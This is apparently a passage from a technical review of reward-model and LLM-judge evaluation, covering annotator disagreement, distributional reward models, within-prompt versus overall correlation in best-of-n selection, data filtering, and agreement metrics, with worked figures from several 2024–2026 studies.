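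The researchers also measured how often a model preferred a harmful answer to a safe refusal on prompts designed to bypass safety training. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of prompts. A model that predicts probabilities for ten score levels preferred it on 32.1% when they used its average score, but on only 13.4% when they used the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution. The ten-level model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The disagreement in the data was partly artificial, because the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite instruction. They did this so that a model couldn't guess from the prompt which instruction applied.

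Zhang and colleagues tried the same loss on real disagreements, and pairwise accuracy was only 53.3% on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2. One possible reason is that the only label the loss uses is which response won. A small difference in mean reward with little spread can give the same win rate as a larger difference with more spread. If response A's reward minus response B's has a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 1, A wins 70% of the time. Doubling both numbers leaves the win rate and the loss unchanged.

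Their alternative also predicts how strongly annotators prefer a response. They treat a reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The two cases above then lead to different predictions:

| Label | Mean 0.52, SD 1 | Mean 1.05, SD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 16% | 41% |
| A slightly better | 35% | 20% |
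| Tie | 34% | 17% |
| B slightly better | 13% | 12% |
| B significantly better | 2% | 10% |

Training fits the predicted percentages to the shares of annotators who chose each label by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. This requires each annotator's label, or at least a count of each label. Zhang and colleagues also let the two rewards correlate during training if many annotators called the pair a tie.

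A second kind of distributional model, trained for HelpSteer2, is a classifier that predicts what share of annotators will give a response each of the five possible ratings. AUROC measures how well each model identifies pairs that divided annotators. It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing gives 0.5.

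| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, wins only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

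The mean-and-variance model with graded labels is as accurate as Bradley-Terry on both datasets, so predicting variance as well doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The classifier is better at identifying pairs in HelpSteer2 on which annotators disagree, but it is about 2 points less accurate, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance with 500 test examples.

The 0.16 improvement in AUROC that Zhang and colleagues report is less impressive than it sounds, because the standard models score below 0.5. The researchers assumed that a small gap between two scores means annotators disagree about the pair. But diverging pairs include at least one significant preference by definition, so a small gap may be a better sign of weak preferences than of disagreement. Reversing the rule would raise the standard models' scores to 0.56 on MultiPref and 0.52 on HelpSteer2, still about 0.05 and 0.13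 below the best distributional models.

With an AUROC of 0.65, the classifier is too inaccurate to label individual pairs automatically, but it can help people decide which examples to review. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an LLM judge, and read the 50 it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, some systems complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. In another six, a system asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other response in five. Nobody coded a random sample of other prompts for comparison, so we don't know how much better the ranking did than random selection.

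### When several answers are acceptable

Disagreement about which response is best can also hide agreement that several are good enough. Someone who asks when Malaysia became independent could reasonably be told 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that choosing a single winner discards answers people would accept.

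Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants judge responses to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses from different language models, and marked each response as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Chua and colleagues call the additional majority-supported responses a hidden consensus.

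The 79% needs a comparison with chance, because participants accepted most of what they read, 625 of 963 responses. Suppose each judgement were an independent draw with that acceptance rate, p = 0.649. The probability that at least two of three participants accept a given response would be

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.717

and the probability that at least two of the three responses reach this majority would be

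q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.805

So a process that knows nothing about Malaysia, the prompts or the participants predicts 80%, or about 86 prompts. Other counts in the study are also close to what independent draws would give:

| | Observed | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted responses | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted responses | 21.5% | 18.3% |
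| Judgements of a prompt in which one person accepts two or more responses | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| Judgements of a prompt in which one person accepts all three | 26.5% | 27.3% |

Twenty-three prompts had several unanimous responses. About 20 would be expected by chance, so the difference is well within random variation. Chua and colleagues present the unanimous count as a check that the result is robust, but a high acceptance rate also explains it.

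The match doesn't mean that participants answered at random. They could have had good reasons for accepting different responses, and their written justifications suggest that some did. When one prompt asked about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations. But we can't infer from the 79% that such reasons produced the pattern, because the overall acceptance rate would produce it anyway. Clustered acceptances would be better evidence, for example if people from Sabah and Sarawak repeatedly accepted the responses that others rejected.

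The study shows how much information is lost by recording only a single winner when most answers are acceptable. In 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most acceptances, so any choice between them was arbitrary. Response A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. Tie-breaking may account for much of A's lead, since a rule that takes the first letter alphabetically would favour A.

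A reward model needn't discard the runners-up, though. With three annotators, regression on the share who accepted each response would give 1.00 to a response all three accepted and 0.67 to one that two accepted. Those scores show that each had majority support, and that information is lost only if a later step keeps just the top response. Acceptance also differs from preference, since someone can accept two answers and still like one much more.

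### Weighting annotators by reliability

Annotator-level labels can also improve the aggregate by showing which annotators are reliable. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table of how often they give each label for each possible correct label. Because the correct labels are unknown, the method starts from the majority vote, estimates the matrices, uses them to revise the probability of each label, and repeats until the estimates settle.

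Suppose a response is equally likely to be good or bad. Two annotators who are right 60% of the time call it good, and one who is right 95% of the time calls it bad. A majority vote makes it good. The probability that it is good is actually

(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.11

StableVal gives the response 0.11 of the credit for a good answer instead of rounding to 0 or 1, and a system's score is its average credit.

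Bonagiri and colleagues wanted rankings of AI systems that would not depend on the choice of annotators. They ranked systems using all the annotators, then using random subsets, and measured how well the rankings matched. On MT-Bench, where 65 annotators had compared six systems and all agreed on only 16.6% of responses, StableVal was the most stable method and majority voting the least. On two other datasets, each with only two systems, every method was perfectly stable. On a small set of medical summaries, majority voting was slightly more stable than StableVal. StableVal's advantage therefore seems to depend on frequent disagreement and enough labels to estimate each annotator's habits.

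A stable ranking can still be wrong. StableVal assumes that each response has one correct label, so an annotator with unusual but consistent tastes looks unreliable and gets less weight. If annotator 4 in the bicycle example regularly wanted fuller explanations than the others, StableVal would treat this as error. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the method could obscure genuine minority views. It is better suited to questions such as whether a summary matches its source than to questions about how long an answer should be.

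### Keeping the individual labels

Most datasets have too few labels per item to show whether people disagree about that item. If 20% of all possible annotators would disagree with the rest about a pair, three randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous 52% of the time. If annotators are evenly split, three will still agree 25% of the time. Annotator-level labels are therefore more useful across many items, from which a model can learn which kinds of prompts and responses divide people. To study particular items with the same number of judgements, a developer would need to collect more labels on fewer items. The 36,000 judgements needed to label 12,000 pairs three times would cover only 3,600 pairs with ten annotators each.

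Storing labels that a developer has already paid for costs almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues collected no new judgements for their study and needed only for the developers to share the existing ones.

Individual labels also make it easier to tell error from taste. A developer can repeat items and also check whether an annotator's choices follow a pattern. MultiPref's 189 annotators each labelled about 225 examples. If one of them picked the shorter response in 170 of 225 pairs while others usually picked the longer one, random error would be a very unlikely explanation. The pattern could still reflect laziness, since shorter responses take less time to read, so the developer would also want to check whether this person notices errors planted in short answers.

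Privacy is a stronger reason for caution. A dataset can link one person's judgements using an arbitrary number instead of a name, but the judgements can still be revealing, especially alongside demographic details. Chua and colleagues kept registration details separate from the data they analysed. Some of their older age bands contained only one participant, and several prompts dealt with race and religion. If such a dataset included age bands, anyone who knew that a particular 70-year-old had taken part could look up their views. For many purposes, a developer could publish the number of annotators who chose each label and keep the links between one person's answers private. Those counts would be enough to train the distributional models above, but not a personalised reward model, which predicts what a particular person will prefer.

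A developer who keeps every label may still have to choose one response, and the choice depends on the rule they use. In the ten annotators' ratings of A, B and C, A has the highest average, B has the most wins, and C has the highest minimum, since nobody rates it below 2. A developer who wanted to avoid giving anyone a terrible answer would choose C. Developers can compare the results of these rules only if they have kept the individual ratings.

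*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps in tasks such as planning a trip for a group: estimating how satisfied each person will be, which is a question of fact, and deciding how much weight each person gets, which is a matter of policy. An LLM judge that gives a plan one overall score does both at once, and its implicit weights can change from one evaluation to the next.

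The researchers rewrote travel plans for two to eight people without changing their content, and had a judge estimate each traveller's satisfaction and how much weight it should get. With the judge's weights, the variance in scores across rewrites was 1.58 times as high for eight people as for two. With equal weights and the same satisfaction estimates, it was 1.20 times as high. For groups of eight, changes in the weights moved a plan's score by an average of 14% of the standard deviation across rewrites, so most of the inconsistency had other causes. Equal weights are stable but may be unfair to someone who can't climb stairs or eat most of the food. An ordinary average over annotators also gives equal weight to everyone the developer happened to hire.

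A chat system can often give different users different answers. A personalised reward model could support this, but it needs many labels from each person, and HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators labelled only about 75 examples each. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on such models relied on simulated disagreements, in which the researchers decided in advance which features people would disagree about and how often. Length, the most common cause of disagreement in the coded pairs, is simple enough that a developer could ask users whether they want short or detailed answers and include that preference in the reward model's prompt.

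## Testing reward models across prompts and within them

The usual test combines responses to many different prompts, whichever labels a developer keeps. In the bicycle and egg example, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the targets, but the model would have picked the lower-rated answer to each question.

### Splitting a score in two

We can write any score as the average for its prompt plus the response's deviation from that average:

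score = prompt mean + deviation

Suppose annotators and a reward model score three answers to a hard tax question and three to an easy recipe question:

| Response | Target | Model's score | Target's deviation | Model's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Tax 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Tax 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 0 |
| Recipe 1 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| Recipe 2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | +1 |
| Recipe 3 | 8 | 6 | +1 | −1 |

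The model scores the recipe answers above the tax answers, as the annotators do, and its scores have a correlation of 0.86 with the target. But the correlation between the two columns of deviations is zero. The model orders three of the six same-prompt pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing, and in best-of-3 selection it picks the second-best answer to both questions.

The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt means and the correlation between deviations:

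r_overall = r_between × √(b_m b_t) + r_within × √((1 − b_m)(1 − b_t))

Here b_m and b_t are the shares of the model's and the target's variance that lie between prompts. Both are 0.86 in the example, so the ranking of answers to the same prompt has a weight of only 0.14.

### Choosing among four answers

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat systems. Each prompt had four responses from Meta's Llama models. Two came from a 70-billion-parameter model given the same instructions, one from that model given different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. GPT-5, as the LLM judge, scored every response from 0 to 100.

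The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for about 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. By the formula above, within-prompt ranking contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The overall correlation would still have been about 0.41 if the judge had ranked each prompt's responses at random, and it would have risen to only 0.63 if the judge's deviations within prompts had matched the reference's perfectly.

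To measure what the judge was worth in best-of-4 selection, Landesberg used recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

where each term is an average reference score. If four responses have scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages 0.74 and the best pick gets 0.90. A recovery of 21% would mean an average of about 0.78. On the real data GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

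Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last two columns are nearly the same because recovery equals the within-prompt correlation when deviations follow a bell curve. In that case, the response with the highest judge score has an expected target deviation of r_within times what perfect selection would get. The rule fails when the scores have a very different shape. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one right response and three wrong ones, Landesberg found a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 and a recovery of 86.7%.

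The gap between the two correlations also depends on the dataset. In a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and the recovery was 30%.

Choosing easier comparisons inflates every figure, as expected from range restriction. For each of the 5,000 prompts, Landesberg had a fifth response that a Llama model had written to be unhelpful. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the four serious responses.

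### Where the reference scores came from

The reference scores are the weakest part of the study. Landesberg took them unchanged from an earlier evaluation project, and the paper's description of the dataset doesn't specify who or what assigned them. If a language model did, the study measures how well one model predicts another's scores. The decomposition would still be correct, but we would learn little from it about human preferences. GPT-5.2's large lead would also be less impressive if a related model had produced the scores.

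Random errors in the reference scores would lower the within-prompt correlation far more than the correlation between prompt means, because averaging four scores partly cancels out the errors. If error made up 10% of the total variance, it would account for about 3% of the variance between prompts but 39% of the variance within them. A low within-prompt correlation can therefore result from errors in the reference scores as well as from the judge's own errors.

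GPT-5.2's result limits how much of the problem this can explain. Unless GPT-5.2 shares the labels' errors, a perfect judge could reach a within-prompt correlation of at least 0.70. Correcting for noise would then raise GPT-5's 0.27 to about 0.38 at most, which is still weak.

### Breaking ties by comparing answers directly

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different ones. As a result, 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, compared with 16.1% in the reference scores. Two or more responses nearly always tied for the top score, so best-of-4 selection was often a random choice among them.

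Landesberg then gave the same judge 7,000 matched pairs and asked directly which response was better, allowing it to answer that they were tied:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

These recovery figures aren't comparable with the earlier 21.0%, because they are for choosing between two responses and 500 of the pairs were easy controls that inflated them. The two columns are comparable with each other because both methods faced the same pairs. The judge could often distinguish responses it had scored equally. In 3,662 pairs, the reference scores differed but the judge had given equal scores. When it compared the responses directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

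Landesberg argues that coarse scores aren't the whole explanation for weak selection, partly because rounding the scores to 20 levels left the results unchanged. But the judge already used only about 20 levels, so the rounding could hardly have changed anything. A better test would have the judge give finer scores from the start.

The benefit of direct comparison is less clear with four responses. In one analysis of 3,741 prompts, ranking responses by how many comparisons they won raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had all six comparisons. When Landesberg collected the full six, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that developers pay for.

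These smaller tests are inconclusive. Judging by the interval on the main result, recovery measured on 40 prompts has a standard error of about 12 points, so either drop could be due to chance. The 79.8% is also far above the 21.0% that GPT-5 recovered on the main benchmark with the same kind of separate scores. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points, so the prompts, responses or reference scores in the small test probably differed in some important way.

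### Filtering answers to many questions

Selecting training data is a different task. A developer may have thousands of responses to different prompts and want to keep the best 30% overall. In the tax and recipe example, the model whose within-prompt ranking was worthless does this perfectly, because the three answers it scores highest are the recipe answers, which also have the three highest targets.

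Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested reward models on this task. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer's validation set, each with four responses, and had each model score all 1,512 responses. For each model, they kept the 454 highest-scoring responses and averaged their human helpfulness ratings. The averages for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Selecting by the human ratings themselves gave 3.73.

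Most of the shortfall from 3.73 came from taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others. If each model had kept its ranking within every prompt but taken the ideal number of responses from each prompt, its average would have risen by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Better ranking within prompts could then have added only another 0.04 to 0.06. These gains are upper limits, because the ideal allocation also benefits from errors in the human ratings.

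Pairwise accuracy misses this ability entirely. As in Bradley-Terry training, a shift that depends only on the prompt,

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

cancels out of the difference r(x, a) − r(x, b) between two responses to the same prompt. Pairwise accuracy and best-of-n selection depend only on such differences, so they stay exactly the same. But adding 7 to the three tax scores in the example would make the developer keep the tax answers instead, and the average target would fall from 7 to 3. Gehrmann criticises reward-model benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, for ignoring calibration, meaning whether a score stands for the same quality wherever it appears. This example shows one way in which that omission can matter.

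### How much the scores vary between prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the between-prompt share of the variance with an intraclass correlation. This correlation is zero on average when responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, though sampling error can make it slightly negative. With four responses per prompt, a plain share of variance would be about 25% in that case, because variation among a prompt's responses also shifts the prompt's mean.

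For human helpfulness ratings, the share was 0.26 on HelpSteer and −0.01 on HelpSteer2's validation set. On HelpSteer2, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for the six reward models and, for the two LLM judges, 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.50 for Claude Haiku 5.5. So these models scored some HelpSteer2 prompts consistently higher than others, though the human ratings showed no such pattern.

The low human share in HelpSteer2 may come from its paired design, which brought out the differences between two responses to the same prompt. The 0.26 on HelpSteer could also include differences between annotators. If one person rated all four responses to a prompt, a generous rater would raise all four scores, and the prompt would seem easy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of responses, raters and procedures.

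Some of the between-prompt variance in the models' scores has little to do with the question. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the scores still clustered by the original prompt, presumably because answers to one question share a subject and style. But the models needed the question to identify which prompts had good answers. On HelpSteer, the correlation between their average scores and the average human ratings was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic instruction.

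A fixed threshold can therefore fail on a new dataset. The researchers set a threshold for each model that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. These thresholds kept 26 to 35% of responses in the other half, but on HelpSteer2 they kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models. Human annotators had given the two datasets similar average helpfulness ratings, although under different guidelines.

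### Training a model on prompt averages

To test whether learning a prompt's average rating improves filtering, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the regression loss into two parts. Let e be the model's error on one response, its score minus the human rating, and let ē be the average error over the prompt's n responses. Then

(1/n) Σ e² = (1/n) Σ (e − ē)² + ē²

The first term on the right penalises errors in the differences among responses to a prompt. The last term penalises a prompt average that is too high or too low.

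The researchers trained three versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. The first learned from both terms, the second used average ratings shuffled among the prompts, and the third omitted the term for the average. They kept everything else the same, trained each version with five random seeds, and tested the models on 1,123 other prompts.

The model with correct averages selected responses with a mean helpfulness 0.118 points higher (interval 0.072 to 0.160) than those selected by the model without the term, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the model with shuffled averages. Yet its pairwise accuracy was slightly lower than that of the model without the term, 0.753 compared with 0.761. A developer who chose between these two models by pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse filter. The same pattern appeared in a model with 0.6 billion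 parameters.

Correct averages also helped when the researchers trained on pairs from HelpSteer2, where the human between-prompt share is near zero. Even with a share near zero, average ratings differ from pair to pair, because some pairs contain two good responses and others two bad ones, about as often as they would by chance. The average distinguishes good pairs from bad ones, which a rating difference alone doesn't. In this experiment, though, the model with correct averages was also better at ranking within prompts (0.681 compared with 0.650 without the term), so some of its advantage may come from that instead of from comparisons between prompts.

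### Subtracting the prompt average

Reward model scores vary so much between prompts that a developer might want to remove that variation before filtering. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this by generating 12 extra responses to each prompt and subtracting the average score of those responses from each candidate's score. This leaves the ranking of candidates within each prompt unchanged.

On HelpSteer, it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. We can trace the loss to the responses that changed places:

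change = share replaced × (average of those added − average of those removed)

For the worst-affected model, subtraction replaced half the selected responses. The responses it added averaged 2.65 and the ones it removed averaged 3.31, so the selection's average fell by 0.33. Before subtraction, this model's selection was about 0.44 points better than a random one, so it lost three-quarters of its advantage.

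The effect also appeared on measures other than helpfulness ratings. On IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, the share of selected responses that followed the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points with subtraction. On news summaries, scored by how much of the key content they included, five of the six models did worse and one was practically unchanged.

The researchers also tested whether better filtering produces a better chat model. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, to compare data filtered by raw scores with data filtered after subtraction. The two filters kept substantially different sets, but LLM judges did not prefer either resulting model.

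That null result is weak evidence that the choice of filter doesn't matter, because the experiment was so noisy that it could easily have missed a real difference. Both trained models won only 50 to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from, so the training had no clear effect. The judges were also inconsistent. When the researchers reversed the order of the responses, one judge gave the same verdict on 22 to 27% of prompts and the other on only 8 to 12%.

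### When differences between prompts matter

Landesberg's results are compatible with those of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. When a developer picks one of several answers to a prompt, the choice depends only on differences such as r(x, a) − r(x, b), and the prompt's average doesn't change these because it affects all the answers equally. Filtering a pool also depends on c(x), because the average affects which prompts contribute answers.

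Between-prompt variance in a reward model's scores helps a filter only if it reflects real differences in quality, as it did at least partly on HelpSteer. In a dataset where human ratings barely vary from prompt to prompt, a reward model that strongly favours some prompts will mostly add noise to the selection.

A higher average rating may not be what the developer wants either. A filter that takes more responses from prompts with good answers can leave a training set with many recipes and few tax questions, even though a chat system may need more practice on tax. Keeping the best response to each prompt would preserve the range of questions but also keep some poor answers. A developer could combine the two rules, for example by keeping the best response to each prompt only if it scores above some minimum.

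Reinforcement learning often resembles choosing among answers. Some methods, like the one used for the teaching pages in CogEvol, reinforce responses that score above their group's average, so any constant added to every score in the group cancels out. Landesberg didn't run any training, so a link between low within-prompt correlation and slower learning is an inference from this arithmetic.

When a developer compares two whole chat systems on the same prompts, subtracting one average score from the other cancels the prompt offsets. If the systems answer different prompts, the one with the easier set may get the higher average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski simulated this by giving five language models different mixtures of prompts in 20 ways. The resulting ranking differed from the ranking on the full set in 0 to 12 of the 20 cases, depending on the reward model.

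### When annotators disagree about the answer

Uncertain labels can make an LLM judge look as good as a person. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) show this in *Beyond Correlation*, which has the same title as the multimedia study mentioned earlier. In MNLI, one of their datasets, each item has five human labels for whether a sentence follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the annotators and 0.72 between their majority label and an LLM judge (Claude 3 Sonnet), so the judge seemed to match human performance.

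Elangovan and colleagues then divided the items by how far annotators agreed:

| Items | Share of dataset | Agreement among annotators (alpha) | Judge and majority (alpha) | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| At least 80% agree, not unanimous | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Less than 80% agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The judge appears to do better than people on disputed items and worse on clear ones. This pattern comes partly from the method, because the researchers defined clear items by perfect human agreement and disputed items by its absence. The judge's 89% agreement on clear items doesn't depend on this comparison. It gave a different answer on about one in nine items where all five people agreed, and disagreement among annotators can't explain those errors.

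The original comparison of 0.72 with 0.70 is also unfair to the annotators. It measures the judge against a majority of five people but measures each person against another individual, who makes more errors than a majority does. Suppose one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.50, so the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of 0.83. A judge that correlates at 0.60 with true quality would correlate at 0.55 with that average. It would seem better than a person, because two people's ratings correlate at only 0.50. But a sixth person's ratings would correlate with the average at 0.65. Developers should therefore compare the judge and a held-out annotator with the same group of other annotators.

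Alpha has the opposite problem when nearly all the labels are the same. In a small comparison of two chat models from MT-Bench, annotators were unanimous on 26 items and preferred one model on 92% of them. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 85% of the items, but alpha was −0.05 because always picking the usual winner would have done at least as well. If both figures were reported, a reader could see that GPT-4 was usually right but that this sample offered little evidence of skill.

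For ratings on which people reasonably differ, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions. They group items by their median human rating and measure the distance between the human ratings in each group, P, and the judge's, Q:

distance = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. If half the people give a 4 and half give a 5, while the judge always gives a 4, the distance is 0.31.

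In tests on news summaries, these distributions showed that one judge never gave the lowest rating for coherence and hardly ever gave the highest, even though 24% of summaries had a median human rating of 5. But a judge could swap its ratings of two summaries in the same group without changing the distance, so this measure can't replace an item-by-item comparison.

### Answers that both seem reasonable

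A form can also create disagreement by making annotators choose one answer when they think two are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem. Suppose 30% of people think a comment is toxic, 30% think it isn't, and 40% could accept either answer. If everyone in the last group answers "no" when forced to choose, 30% of the labels will be "toxic", although 70% of people would accept that label.

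An LLM judge with the same mixture of views might answer "yes" whenever it would accept either answer, so it would call the comment toxic 70% of the time and seem to disagree with people. Another judge that calls it toxic 30% of the time, and never accepts both answers, would seem to match them. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal the mixture, even if annotators make no mistakes. Adding an option such as "either answer is reasonable" solves this.

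In simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. When the form let annotators express every view, one rating per item worked about as well as three on the forced-choice form. But decisions based on one rating differed from the population's decision on 30% of items, so that form doesn't fully replace having more annotators.

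The researchers also tested five older language models as judges of toxic comments. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category, and the researchers didn't know how many people in that category would also have accepted "toxic". Which model was the best judge depended on that unknown share. If it was zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as the human group on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If it was 40%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the group on 42% of comments and Mistral Small on 100%.

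A judge that called nearly every comment toxic would score terribly when few comments counted as toxic and perfectly when they all did. Mistral Small's results fit that pattern. If it judged this way, its 100% comes from a target with almost no variance and is no evidence of whether it can distinguish one comment from another.

### The figures a validation report needs

For best-of-n selection, Landesberg recommends reporting at least the overall correlation, the within-prompt correlation, recovery and the share of prompts on which the judge picks the best response. Readers also need some evidence about the labels, and developers who plan to filter data need a test of filtering. Confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent.

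The table below applies this fuller list to GPT-5 on Landesberg's main benchmark:

| Figure | Why a reader needs it | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of prompts and responses, and where the responses came from | To see how alike the responses are | 5,000 prompts, four Llama responses each |
| Between-prompt share of variance in the labels and the scores | To interpret the overall correlation | 81% and 74% |
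| Correlation overall and within prompts | To separate easy prompts from good rankings | 0.47 and 0.27 |
| Ties within prompts | To see how often selection is random | 66.5% |
| Recovery and share of best responses picked | To judge best-of-n selection | 21.0% and 31.6% |
| Average quality of a filtered set, beside a random one | To judge filtering | Not part of the study |
| Reliability of the labels, overall and within prompts | To estimate the highest score a model could reach | Needs more than one label per response |
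| Accuracy where annotators were unanimous | To find errors that label noise can't explain | Needs more than one label per response |

The two rows about the labels don't require relabelling the whole benchmark. If a second person rated the four responses to each of 200 prompts, the developer would have 800 pairs of ratings. If the within-prompt reliability were near 0.5, the correlation between the two people's deviations would estimate it to within about 0.06. Three ratings per response would be better for checking unanimous items, since two careless annotators can agree by chance.

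## Ratings compared with pairwise choices

In Landesberg's tests, an LLM judge was much better at picking one of two responses when it compared them directly than when it scored each one separately. This doesn't establish whether people's choices make a better target than their ratings, and testing that requires both kinds of label on the same responses. Few datasets have both, since a developer who plans to use one format has little reason to pay for the other.

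### Choices for responses with ratings

HelpSteer2-Preference is the main exception. Wang and colleagues had HelpSteer2's annotators rate both responses to a prompt and then choose the better one, scoring their preference from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero for a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs.

The researchers wanted pairwise choices because two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even when one is better, as with annotator 1's bicycle ratings. Wang and colleagues had also tried converting ratings into pairwise labels, but the Bradley-Terry models trained on them did comparatively poorly.

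They filtered the choices much as they had filtered the ratings, which removed 10% of pairs. They then averaged the three remaining choices for each pair, rounded the result, and dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1. That left 7,118 pairs.

The choices mostly match the ratings. The strength of preference correlates at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness. About 27% of pairs have equal helpfulness scores, and annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of these, or about 12% of all pairs. In another 7.4% of pairs, the ratings differed but the choices produced no winner.

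Wang and colleagues take the 45.5% as evidence that choices can separate responses more finely than ratings. But a form without a tie option would produce many such preferences by chance. The filter has the same effect here as in the earlier coin-flip example. If a fifth of the pairs had five annotators and the rest had three, roughly as with the original ratings, and each annotator chose −1 or 1 by coin flip, 40% of pairs would show a "consistent" preference. New annotators would have to judge the same pairs to show how many of the preferences are real.

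### Reward models trained on each format

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tuning the learning rate separately for each. They also tried starting Bradley-Terry training from the finished helpfulness regression model. These are the overall RewardBench scores:

| Training | From the base model | From the regression model |
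|---|---|---|
| Regression, five aspects | 92.4 | – |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, strength as a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss scaled by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

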